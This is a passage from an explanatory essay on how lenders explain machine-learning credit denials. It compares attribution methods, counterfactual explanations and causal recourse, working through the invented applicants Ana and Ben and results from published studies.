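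Ana's debt also scores 0, since paying it all off would not be enough on its own. Her income is responsive, but its score depends on the assumed maximum. If her income could rise in steps of $1,000 up to $70,000, 9 of the 20 possible raises would be enough, giving a score of 0.45. With a ceiling of $200,000, the score is 0.93. Ben's income scores 0 with the lower ceiling and 0.74 with the higher one. A high score therefore means that many imaginable changes would work, but it is weak evidence that the applicant could make any of them. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the scores as upper bounds when the constraints contain only what nobody could dispute.

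### What the lending study found

The study used three public datasets on whether people repaid their loans. HELOC covers 5,842 people with home equity lines of credit, German covers 1,000 borrowers, and Give Me Some Credit covers 120,268. On each, Cheon and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum much like the invented rule, and two models that combine many decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost. They simplified the features into a limited number of values so that they could check every possible change, and applied only the indisputable constraints. The denied people fell into three groups:

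| Dataset and model | One change is enough | Several changes needed | No change works |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| HELOC, random forest | 31.7% | 37.0% | 31.3% |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% |
| German, logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| German, random forest | 48.0% | 23.4% | 28.6% |
| German, XGBoost | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
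| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 93.2% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% |

People in the last column have a fixed prediction, meaning the model would deny them at every point in their reachable set. Their number depends heavily on the model. On HELOC, the share of denied people with no way to get approved was more than twice as large under XGBoost as under logistic regression. Real applicants would do worse than the table suggests, because it leaves out personal limits such as Ben's chances of earning $102,000.

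Cheon and colleagues then wrote an explanation for every denied person, listing the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. They chose four because the CFPB advises against giving more. They also tried dropping unchangeable features first and then listing the top four of the rest. The next table gives the percentage of explanations with no responsive features. The last column, calculated from the previous table, gives the lowest percentage any method could reach, since many people had no responsive feature to list.

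| Dataset and model | LIME | SHAP | LIME, changeable features only | SHAP, changeable features only | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 92.7% | 77.3% | 76.8% | 70.3% | 59.0% |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 93.2% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| German, logistic regression | 91.7% | 100.0% | 59.4% | 65.1% | 25.8% |
| German, XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 67.3% | 31.8% |
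| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 65.5% | 46.8% | 56.0% | 33.1% | 27.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 41.8% | 43.3% | 31.6% | 30.6% | 24.0% |

SHAP's choice of features accounts for only part of its high HELOC figure of 77.3 percent. About three quarters of those explanations went to people who could not have reversed the decision with any single change. Among the 41.0 percent who did have a responsive feature, SHAP listed at least one for a little over half, and LIME for fewer than one in five. On the German data, most of the failures came from the methods. With logistic regression, 74.2 percent of denied people could have reversed the decision by changing one feature, but SHAP didn't list such a feature for any of them.

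Dropping unchangeable features helped less than one might expect, lowering SHAP's figure only from 77.3 to 70.3 percent on HELOC with logistic regression. This is because a feature can be changeable without being responsive, like Ana's debt. Dropping these features also doesn't help people whose predictions are fixed, who still receive a list of reasons. One of them got an explanation naming the average age of their accounts and their credit card balances relative to their limits, neither of which could have changed the result, although both look like things a person could work on.

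Cheon and colleagues propose listing the features with the highest responsiveness scores instead, leaving out any that aren't responsive. On HELOC with logistic regression, the 41.0 percent who could get approved with one change would receive an average of 2.3 features, and everyone else would receive none. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people with fixed predictions and alerting developers or regulators. A US lender couldn't withhold the principal reasons for a denial, because ECOA entitles every denied applicant to them. It could use responsiveness scores to add advice to the notice, or to find out before using a model how many people the model would shut out.

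### When even the right feature misleads

Principal reasons need not include the amount or direction of the change needed, so an applicant may change the right feature and still be denied. To see how often this could happen, Cheon and colleagues trained another XGBoost model on Give Me Some Credit, this time keeping the exact values of features such as income. They tested 500 possible values of each changeable feature for each of 23,459 denied people.

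Credit use appeared in 32.3 percent of the SHAP explanations, but changing it could have led to approval in only about a tenth of those. Sometimes only certain ranges of credit use led to approval. One person was using 99 percent of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66 percent, denied them at 55 percent, and approved them again below about 50 percent. If they had paid off debt steadily, they could have moved from a level where they would be approved to one where they would be denied, without knowing it.

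Monthly income appeared in 48.1 percent of the explanations and was responsive in about a fifth of those. In 10.7 percent of cases, the applicant would have had to earn less. One applicant who earned $4,100 a month could have been approved by earning at least $581 less. Fewer than 7 percent of explanations from SHAP or LIME contained a feature that was responsive, stayed responsive beyond some threshold, and had to move in the direction people would expect, and no explanation consisted entirely of such features.

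Barocas and colleagues thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would be allowed to learn that a lower income is better. The experiment doesn't prove them wrong, since it used a research model with no rule against such patterns. Nair and colleagues list monotonicity among the properties a lender should want, and their case study uses a neural network built to have it. A lender that insists on monotonicity would avoid the absurd cases, but Ana would still have to guess how large a raise she needs.

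### Limits that better software cannot remove

Two theoretical results suggest that a better attribution method would not solve these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, SHAP cannot reliably show how a prediction would respond if the features changed. In the paper's experiments with neural networks, SHAP did little better than random guessing at finding recourse. LIME could do better on simple tables of data but did worse than SHAP on HELOC, so a lender can't rely on either.

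*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) shows that two reasonable requirements for attribution scores can conflict. The scores should point to a change that would reverse the decision whenever such a change is within reach, and nearly identical applicants should receive nearly identical scores. Suppose a model approves low and high values of a feature and denies those in the middle. An applicant just below the midpoint should move down, and one just above it should move up, so the scores must switch direction abruptly between two nearly identical people. The paper proves that for some models, no attribution method can meet both requirements. The result doesn't apply to every model. Ana's rule, in which more income always helps, causes no such conflict.

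### The defense that importance answers a different question

None of this proves that SHAP chose the wrong principal reasons. A lender could fairly reply that Cheon and colleagues tested it for something it was never meant to do. Attribution is supposed to identify what counted against the applicant, and Cheon and colleagues accept that it can. Telling Ben about his bankruptcy fails the standard of responsiveness, but it correctly explains why the lender denied him.

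The defense succeeds when a lender offers the reasons only as reasons and can justify the comparison behind them. Ben's letter passes this test because bankruptcy comes first under both of the CFPB's comparisons. Ana's is harder to defend because her income is the leading reason under one comparison and not a reason under the other. If a lender tells her that income was the main problem, that statement partly reflects the group it chose for comparison, which the letter doesn't mention. The defense fails for a reference like the $150,000 earner, because comparing Ben with that person is a poor way to identify even what counted against him.

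It also fails when the lender presents the list as guidance, or has good reason to expect applicants to read it that way. Congress wanted the notices to help people improve their credit, and someone who reads that their card balances are too high will naturally think of paying them down. Importance scores give the lender no basis for implying that this would work, but the lender can use the model to check. It could tell Ana that its reasons were her income and length of employment, and add that $12,000 more income would have been enough on its own, while paying off her debt would not.

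## Finding the smallest change that would reverse the decision

Ana could reach a score of 60 in countless ways. She could earn $12,000 more, stay three more years in her job, or combine a smaller raise with one more year. A letter can't usefully list them all, so the lender needs a way to choose which to give her as a counterfactual explanation. Most methods look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. To find it, the lender must decide whether earning $12,000 more is a smaller change than staying three more years in the job.

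### What the search minimizes

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search into a calculation. Their method looks for the imagined file x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the applicant's real file, and x′ is a copy with some values changed.
- f(x′) is the model's score for the changed file, and y′ is the target score. Ana's real file scores 48, and her target is 60.
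- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two files, a single number for how much has changed.
- λ (lambda) sets how much missing the target counts relative to distance.

The squared term is zero when the changed file hits the target, and the distance is zero when nothing has changed. If λ is very small, the best solution is to leave the file unchanged. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to fit the data, whereas this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data, so much of the same software can do both. The formula remains standard, and *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) starts from nearly the same one.

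### Putting dollars and years on one scale

To compare dollars with years, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by a measure of how much that feature varies in the lender's data, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features of (size of the change ÷ MAD of the feature)

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. Suppose five past applicants earned $36,000, $48,000, $50,000, $62,000 and $90,000. The median income is $50,000. The five incomes differ from it by $14,000, $2,000, $0, $12,000 and $40,000, and the MAD is the median of those differences, $12,000. Measured in MADs, a $12,000 raise is a change of 1.0.

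Wachter and colleagues chose the MAD over the usual standard deviation because extreme values have little effect on it. If the top earner made $900,000 instead of $90,000, the MAD would still be $12,000, but the standard deviation would rise from about $18,000 to about $340,000, and any ordinary raise would look tiny by comparison.

"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" shows why scaling matters, using a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and LSAT entrance exam score. One student had a GPA of 2.7, an LSAT score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, the nearest set of values that produced an average prediction had an LSAT score of 20.6 and an impossible GPA of 8.4. GPAs span a much smaller range than LSAT scores, so even an absurd change in GPA counted as small.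 When distances were scaled by the median absolute deviation, the GPA stayed at 2.7 and the LSAT score rose to 34.9.

Now suppose that Ana's lender has MADs of $12,000 for income, 2 years for time in the job and $5,000 for debt. Each point she gains adds 0.083 to the distance if it comes from income, 0.125 if it comes from time in the job and 0.2 if it comes from paying off debt. The search therefore changes only her income, by an amount that depends on λ:

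| λ | Change in Ana's income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | none | 48.0 |
| 0.01 | +$7,833 | 55.8 |
| 0.1 | +$11,583 | 59.6 |
| 1 | +$11,958 | 59.96 |

As λ grows, the answer approaches the $12,000 that she needs.

### Why few changes are better than many

The search changes a single feature because the distance adds up the scaled changes without squaring them. Squaring would make one large change count for more than several small ones, so the search would tend to spread the change across several features. Ana's nearest approved file would then have about $7,400 more income, ten more months in the job and $1,300 less debt. Wachter and colleagues prefer explanations that change few features, a property called sparsity, because they are easier to communicate and understand.

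Their distance encourages sparsity but doesn't guarantee it. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods, testing each on up to 50 people with unfavorable predictions. On a credit dataset with 20 features and a linear model, two methods changed one feature per person and four changed all 20. Wachter and colleagues' method changed 7.7 on average. It also had the shortest average distance of any method, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. The average distances for the two single-feature methods were more than two and a half times as long. A lender that wants its letters to list few changes may therefore have to recommend larger ones. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every measure.

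Their tests also show that a search can fail. Wachter and colleagues' method found an approved file for everyone with the linear model, but for only 70 percent with a neural network. Finding the nearest approved file for such a model is computationally intractable in general, and *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that most methods are heuristics, or practical shortcuts. If one returns nothing, a change that would work may still exist.

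### The same rule can give different advice

Suppose a second lender uses the same scoring rule, but its past applicants have more similar incomes and more varied job histories. Its median absolute deviations are $8,000 for income, 3 years for time in the job and, like the first lender's, $5,000 for debt.

| Change that would bring Ana to 60 | Distance, first lender | Distance, second lender |
|---|---|---|
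| $12,000 more income | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 more years in the job | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| No debt and $2,000 more income | 2.17 | 2.25 |

The first lender would tell Ana to earn more, and the second would tell her to stay in her job longer. Both would be right that their suggested change leads to approval. They disagree only about which change is smallest, and the disagreement comes from their data rather than from anything about Ana. A year in the job counts as much as $6,000 of income in the first lender's data and about $2,700 in the second's.

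This is the problem with the second assumption Barocas and colleagues identified, that the training data are enough to put different features on one scale. In a similar example of theirs, a year of work is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. They argue that what matters to the applicant is how much money, effort or time a change would take, and this differs from person to person.

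The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how much people differ from each other, so it can't measure how hard it is for any of them to change. Incomes vary widely partly because people have different occupations, and few can switch at will. If the MAD for income doubled to $24,000, Ana's raise would count as half as large a change, although it would be no easier to get.

A version of this problem arises in philosophy, where on one influential account a counterfactual is true if it holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, object that similarity is vague and that different ways of ranking worlds can give contradictory results. The problem is milder in Ana's case because "Had you earned $12,000 more, we would have approved your loan" is true under either lender's scale, provided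 the rest of her file stays the same. Only the claim that this is the smallest change depends on the scale.

Wachter and colleagues called their distance measure a "sensible first choice" and expected users to refine it for the task at hand. They did not claim that it measured effort. They also wanted explanations to help people find errors in their data, and the difficulty of a change does not matter for that purpose. Assuming that a smaller distance means less effort causes harm when a lender presents the nearest change as the easiest one.

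### What people choose when they compare changes

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer the nearest change. In a pilot study, 20 online workers each looked at 20 rejected loan applications and chose between two ways to get each one approved. The first option was nearer by ordinary scaled distance, and the second was nearer after the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. Participants picked the first option about 64 percent of the time.

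The result is poor for ordinary distance, since coin flips would give 50 percent, and worse for the researchers' weights. A lender that replaces the MAD with its own opinion about what applicants find hard may do no better. Contrary to the researchers' assumption, one participant would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than ask for a smaller loan.

In the main study, Choudhury and colleagues estimated separate weights for each of 41 people from their choices between 25 pairs of options. In a second session, the participants chose between the nearest option by ordinary distance and one that was nearer by their own weights. They picked the personalized option 80.2 percent of the time. Many also had limits beyond which they rejected a change. One said a raise of more than 20 percent would mean changing jobs. Ana's $12,000 raise is 24 percent, so that person would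 have rejected the first lender's advice.

The study is strong evidence that people weigh the same changes differently, as Barocas and colleagues had argued. It is weaker evidence about real effort, because the participants only imagined being applicants and never had to make the changes they chose. The researchers also recruited some of them through student mailing lists.

Asking applicants about their preferences is therefore a promising solution. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) had already proposed a way to learn a person's costs from a few questions, but did not test it on real users. Distance between feature values is still the most widely used measure of cost, according to *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026). In *ElliCE*, Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) allow for weights that reflect the cost of changing a feature, but use plain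 distance in their experiments. Budde and colleagues let individuals rule out some changes and mark others as unwelcome, but also report costs as plain distance to compare people with different preferences.

### Barring changes that nobody can make

Before a lender can apply the formula to Ben, it needs a distance for removing a bankruptcy. It can't calculate one by dividing by the MAD, because the MAD can be zero. If the lender codes a bankruptcy as 1 and a clean record as 0, and 10 percent of applicants have a bankruptcy, the median and the MAD are both 0.

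Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, count any change of category as a distance of 1. They considered measures based on how common each category is, but noted that these may not reflect how hard a change is. A new degree is hard to get no matter how many people have one. Counting every change as 1 doesn't measure difficulty either, since it treats having a bankruptcy erased as no harder than changing any other category.

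Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, describe a common choice, which is to add these 1s to the scaled changes in the numerical features. Using the first lender's MADs, Ben's options are:

| Change that would get Ben approved | Distance |
|---|---|
| No bankruptcy | 1.0 |
| $36,000 more income | 3.0 |
| 9 more years in the job | 4.5 |

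His nearest counterfactual is "Had you had no bankruptcy on file, we would have approved your loan."

Applied strictly, the 2017 formula's squared term penalizes a score for overshooting the target as well as for falling short. Without the bankruptcy, Ben would score 64, so as λ grows, the best solution becomes no bankruptcy and $4,000 *less* income, which scores exactly 60. Mothilal and colleagues avoid such strange results with a penalty that disappears once the score is safely past the threshold.

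Someone who has been bankrupt cannot act on advice to have no bankruptcy, so methods usually bar the search from changing certain features. Mothilal and colleagues let users name the features that may change and set limits on the rest, such as a maximum income. Other methods also restrict the direction of change, so that age, for example, can only go up. With the bankruptcy barred, Ben's nearest counterfactual becomes "Had you earned $36,000 more, we would have approved your loan." Under the second lender's MADs, the nearest counterfactual would instead be nine more years in his job. By then, the bankruptcy might be about to leave his credit report.

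The bar reliably removes advice that is impossible for everyone, but it also leaves the main reason for the denial out of Ben's explanation. The remaining advice is no easier to follow, because the search moves on to the next nearest change, however far away that is, and still measures distance with the MAD. A general bar also doesn't cover limits that apply only to one applicant.

### Requiring a realistic result

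Changes that are possible individually may together produce a file that no real person would have. For instance, the search might add a doctorate to a teenager's file without changing their age. Researchers call a counterfactual plausible if it resembles real cases.

Asael and colleagues check plausibility with rules that software can extract from data. Each rule forbids a combination of values, such as a doctorate held by someone under 17 or ten or more bedrooms in a Manhattan apartment. They tested counterfactuals from DiCE, Mothilal and colleagues' method, on four datasets, and between 55.9 and 100 percent broke at least one rule, depending on the dataset. Asael and colleagues' method moves each DiCE suggestion to a nearby record that obeys the rules and checks that this record still gets the desired prediction. None of its results broke a rule, and on most datasets the distance from the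 original record grew by less than 10 percent.

The repair is easy, but the rules are only as good as the data. Suppose that none of the lender's past applicants earned more than $55,000 with less than three years in their job. A rule based on those records would stop the first lender from telling Ana to earn $62,000 now. The nearest permitted file would have $8,000 more income and one more year in the job. Yet Ben earns $66,000 after two years in his job, so the combination is possible, and the rule excludes it only because the records contain no example of it.

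A realistic file can also be one the applicant cannot reach, so a lender has to check both whether the file is realistic and whether the applicant can reach it. Most people have no bankruptcy, so a file in which Ben has none would count as plausible even if he cannot reach it. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, call a change feasible if it respects the limits on what the individual can alter, and plausible if the resulting file is realistic among people with favorable outcomes.

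### Offering several different changes

If the lender doesn't know what Ana would find easiest, it can offer her several counterfactuals to choose from. But the nearest few tend to be almost identical, such as earning $12,000 more or $13,000 more, which gives her little choice.

DiCE addresses this by searching for a whole set of counterfactuals at once. It minimizes the average penalty for missing the target plus the average distance from the applicant's file, minus a bonus for diversity. To calculate the bonus for two counterfactuals, take the distance D between them and compute

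diversity = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + D)²

When distances are calculated with the first lender's MADs, raises of $12,000 and $13,000 are 0.083 apart and have a diversity of 0.15. A $12,000 raise and three more years in the job are 2.5 apart and have a diversity of 0.92. For larger sets, DiCE measures diversity with the determinant of a table of such comparisons, which is close to 1 when all the options are far apart and close to 0 when any two are nearly the same.

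Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets, including one of loans from the online lender LendingClub, and found that it produced more varied sets than methods without the bonus. Nearly all of its suggestions achieved the desired result, but they were further from the original files. A lender has to decide how much extra distance to accept for more variety, and a formula can't determine the right amount. The experiments didn't involve any applicants, so they don't show whether applicants would find the extra options useful.

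Newer methods leave fewer of these choices to the lender. Sabu and colleagues draw many feasible and realistic files at random, favoring those close to the applicant's, sort them into groups and offer one from each group. The number of options therefore depends on how many distinct ones the applicant has, rather than being fixed in advance. *P²CE* (2026) measures the average change, the largest change and the number of changed features separately instead of relying on a single distance, and keeps every option that no other option beats on all three. However, to compare numerical features, it still divides by how much each one varies in the data, here measured by the standard deviation.

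Diverse sets are the most practical way to deal with the second assumption, because Ana can compare the options using what she knows about her own life. She can aim for the raise if she expects a promotion, or wait if she likes her job and isn't in a hurry. The lender doesn't have to ask about her family or her health, but each extra option reveals a little more about its model.

The approach helps only people who can manage at least one of the options. If the search cannot change Ben's bankruptcy, his options might be to earn $36,000 more, stay in his job nine more years, or pay off all his debt and earn $26,000 more. These options are varied, but he may be unable to manage any of them.

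## Turning feature changes into steps a particular person can take

Ana can change the income in her file only by doing something, such as finding a better-paid job, asking for a raise or working more hours, and what she does may change other features too. The first assumption Barocas and colleagues identified is that a change in a feature clearly corresponds to a real action. They add that advice to change one feature also assumes everything else stays the same while the applicant follows it.

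### The same raise can lead to approval or denial

"Had you earned $12,000 more, we would have approved your loan" doesn't tell Ana how to earn it. The obvious way to get a 24 percent raise is to change employers, and that would set her years in current job back to zero. With her debt still at $10,000, her options look like this:

| What Ana does | Income | Years in current job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
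| Takes a new job at $62,000 and reapplies at once | $62,000 | 0 | 52 |
| Works more hours in her present job for $12,000 more | $62,000 | 2 | 60 |
| Stays two more years and gets a $4,000 raise | $54,000 | 4 | 60 |
| Takes the new job at $62,000 and reapplies after two years | $62,000 | 2 | 60 |

If Ana changes jobs and reapplies at once, she will be denied even though she did exactly what the letter suggested. To be approved immediately, she would need a new job that paid $70,000, and one that paid less than $58,000 would lower her score. Ben would also be denied, because a new job with the $36,000 raise from his letter would raise his score only to 52.

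The advice can also overstate the change needed, because people who stay in a job often get raises. If Ben's salary rose by $2,000 a year, he would gain 6 points a year instead of 4 and qualify in six years rather than nine.

Barocas and colleagues make the same point with a chart of income against length of employment. A person who changes jobs lands on the denied side of the line, while one who waits for a raise lands on the approved side. How long a change takes also matters. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If getting the raise would take six months of grueling work, the applicant might as well just stay in the job, since the extra six months would be enough to qualify.

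Applicants may also change a feature in ways the lender never intended. Ana could pay off her recorded debt with an unrecorded loan from a relative, which would raise her score without making her safer to lend to. Barocas and colleagues treat such gaming as a special case of the gap between features and actions.

### Searching only among allowed changes

One technical answer is to tell the software which changes are possible. Ustun and colleagues look for the solution to this problem:

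minimize cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the applicant's file, a is a list of amounts to add to its features, f is the model, and A(x) is the set of changes the lender considers possible for someone with that file. For Ana, A(x) might include increases in her income and years in the job, and reductions in her debt down to zero. The software searches a grid of such changes and returns the easiest one that works, or proves that none works. It can then rule out that combination of features and search again, which gives the applicant a list of options called a flipset.

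The method works for models that are weighted sums, and the lender can choose the cost. Ustun and colleagues suggest one based on percentiles, in which a change costs more the fewer people are already above the applicant:

cost of raising a feature = log(share of people above the old value ÷ share above the new value)

Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income has a difficulty score of log(0.50 ÷ 0.45), or 0.11, while moving from the 90th to the 95th has a score of log(0.10 ÷ 0.05), or 0.69. This is more realistic than giving every extra dollar the same score, but it still treats equal percentile changes in different features as equally hard unless an expert adjusts the weights.

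Ustun and colleagues also used percentiles to compare how much people would have to change to be approved by different models. On records of 30,000 credit card customers, they trained a series of models with increasingly strong penalties for using many features. Accuracy barely changed, but people had to make larger changes. Among those who had a way to be approved, the median person had to move some feature by at least 39 percentiles under the strongest penalty, compared with 20 under the weakest. More people also had no way to be approved, because of a feature that recorded whether they had ever defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest recording only recent defaults instead.

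A second experiment compared a model trained on 112,500 borrowers with one trained on the same data without the 14,380 people under 35. Both were set to approve the same share of applicants. The median young adult had to move a feature by 14 percentiles under the first model and by 66 under the second. A lender with few young customers in its records may therefore give young applicants advice that is much harder to follow, even if the advice is correct.

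Some flipsets are close to instructions. One person, whose last card payment was $0, could get credit by making a $790 card payment. But in an experiment with German credit data, one option for an unemployed man was to halve the loan he asked for, repay it four months sooner, build up his checking account, drop his co-applicant, find a guarantor and stop being unemployed. The rules allowed each of these changes, but he couldn't learn from a list of feature values how to get a job or how getting one would affect the rest of his file.

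A lender can add rules that link features, such as one that sets years in current job to zero when an applicant changes employers. But someone has to think of the rule, and it would have to apply only when the applicant earns more by changing employers.

### Modeling the effects of an action

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) propose a more general approach that models how features affect each other. A structural causal model has one equation for each feature, which calculates that feature from the other features that cause it and a term for unrecorded causes. An action is an intervention that sets one or more features to new values, and the equations determine the values of the rest.

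In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved, which gives a total of $200,000. If the two features were independent, the applicant would need either a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But suppose people save 30 percent of their salary:

savings = 0.3 × salary + u

The effect of a raise to $85,000 then takes three steps to calculate:

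1. Find this applicant's unrecorded term: u = $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate the savings: 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The new total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. The recommended raise would have been $25,000 if the features were assumed to be independent.

Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the features named in a counterfactual explanation will, in general, produce the full set of feature values it describes only if those features don't affect any others. They tested a method that accounts for such effects on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938, the nearest counterfactual was to be six years older. Under the causal method, he would wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period. By their measure, this took 42 percent less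 effort. Across 50 people with unfavorable predictions, following the nearest counterfactual took on average 39 percent more effort than the causal method with one type of model and 65 percent more with another. These differences are real only if the causal equations are right, and Karimi and colleagues estimated those equations by fitting straight lines to the data.

Side effects can also work against the applicant. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit. An applicant who has an income of 1 and spends 0.5 would qualify by earning 0.5 more if their spending stayed the same. If they spend a fraction α of any extra income, they need to earn 0.5 ÷ (1 − α) more. An applicant who spends half of each raise would therefore need to earn 1 more, and no raise would be enough for one who spends all of it.

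The causal approach also improves on simply dividing features into changeable and unchangeable ones. Karimi and colleagues point out that a person can't directly set their credit score, but it may rise when their savings do. A lender should therefore stop the software from recommending a higher credit score as an action, but let the score change in response to other actions.

Yet this would not be enough to correct Ana's letter. Moving to a higher-paying job would change both her income and her time in the job, while a raise from her present employer would change only her income. Because a higher income does not itself shorten her time in the job, a model with equations only for features would treat "set income to $62,000" as a single intervention and leave her two years in the job unchanged. Karimi and colleagues mention the case of a higher-paying job that changes income and length of employment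 together, but leave it to later work.

In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) start from the actions instead. They treat the applicant's present file as the start of a plan and the approved file as its goal. Each action has a cost, which may differ from person to person, and a probability of leading to each possible result. Ana's plan could include "ask for a raise" and "apply for other jobs" as separate actions, each with its own effects on her file. This is the right structure for her problem, but a lender would need to know how likely she is to get the raise. Singh and colleagues built only a proof of concept and wrote the explanations for their study by hand.

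### What happens when the causal model is wrong

A lender rarely knows the true causal equations, and more data may not help. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that when an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its result for an individual without knowing those equations. Their proof uses two models that nobody could tell apart by observation or experiment. The models differ only in whether a high value of a person's unrecorded term raises or lowers one feature. Every value of the term is equally common, so the population looks the same either way. For one particular person, however, the first model predicts that an action would bring the feature to its minimum, and the second predicts its maximum.

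To see how much this matters, the same researchers simulated loan applicants with seven features and known causal equations. They gave each method the correct diagram of which features affect which, but not the equations. The table shows how often the advice would have worked for three types of lending model:

| How the method estimated the equations | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
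|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| Flexible curves | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| Average over many possible curves, with a safety margin | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The failed advice fell only slightly short of what was needed. With logistic regression, the straight-line method recommended changes averaging 15.4 percent of a feature's range, compared with 15.8 percent for advice based on the true equations. Many applicants would probably have made nearly all the effort required and still been denied. The method in the last row avoided this by recommending changes averaging 18.0 percent. Another method, which estimated the average effect on similar people instead of the effect on one individual, worked 93 or 94 percent of the time with logistic regression but recommended changes of about 22 to 24 percent.

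All these methods used the correct diagram, which a real lender may not have. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose savings and debt are related. The data can't show whether saving more reduces debt or whether debt prevents saving. The advice that takes the least effort under each explanation fails if the other is true. Advice to change both savings and debt takes slightly more effort and works either way.

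Such cautious advice isn't always available. Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 20 features each. When they required advice to work under every diagram that fit the data, they could advise 341 people, and the advice worked for 251 of them (74 percent). When they relaxed the requirement, they could advise 436 people, but the advice worked for only 184 (42 percent).

Causal methods are more convincing as a criticism of ordinary counterfactual explanations than as a way to write letters advising applicants. Tests of whether the advice worked used simulated people, because the true causal equations are known only in simulation. Newer work, including *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), often still takes the causal model as given. Even a correct model describes the applicant's unrecorded circumstances at the time of the first application, and Plečko and colleagues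 point out that these may have changed by the second application. They compare this to a student who retakes an exam with the same ability but after a different amount of sleep.

### Limits that differ from person to person

The lender could not tell whether Ana is free to work more hours even from a perfect causal model of applicants in general. Barocas and colleagues doubt that applicants could always list every relevant constraint, even if the lender asked.

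Budde and colleagues studied what happens when a lender does ask. They call it a hard limit when a person rules out changing a feature, and a soft limit when the person could change it but would find that harder than changing something else. They propose asking applicants before generating any advice, at some cost to privacy, and consider three ways to do it:

- Applicants sort features into those they can and cannot change.
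- They also rank the changeable ones by difficulty.
- They score each feature's difficulty on a fixed scale, and mark any they cannot change.

The software then excludes the features a person has ruled out and multiplies the penalty for changing each remaining feature by a weight that increases with how hard that feature is to change.

Budde and colleagues used two datasets. The first, Loan, is partly synthetic, based on German credit records, and has known causal equations. Its applicants can in principle change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The second, Give Me Some Credit, which Cheon and colleagues also used, contains data on real borrowers. Budde and colleagues had to assume a causal diagram for it, and they treated income, credit use, and the numbers of real-estate loans and open credit lines as changeable. For both datasets, they simulated the individual limits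 instead of asking people.

They compared two ways of finding advice on the Loan data. An exhaustive search used the true equations and rejected any result that looked less realistic than the applicant's original file. A neural network gave advice much faster, but its training only favored realistic results and did not guarantee them. The next table shows the results as people could act on fewer of the four features. "Cost" in the table is the average distance between old and new feature values, without the personal weights.

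| Features each person can act on | Search: advice works | Search: cost | Network: advice works | Network: result is realistic | Network: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 | 99.9% | 88.6% | 0.069 |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 | 99.5% | 68.9% | 0.073 |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 | 99.1% | 48.1% | 0.090 |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 | 83.6% | 25.8% | 0.076 |

The search found realistic advice for nearly everyone when all four features were available, but failed for almost half when only two were. As features were removed, the network maintained its success rate by recommending files that were less and less like those of real people. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the network's success rate fell from 88.0 to 75.3 percent when each person could act on only a random selection of features, and the share of realistic results fell from 95.6 to 88.6 percent.

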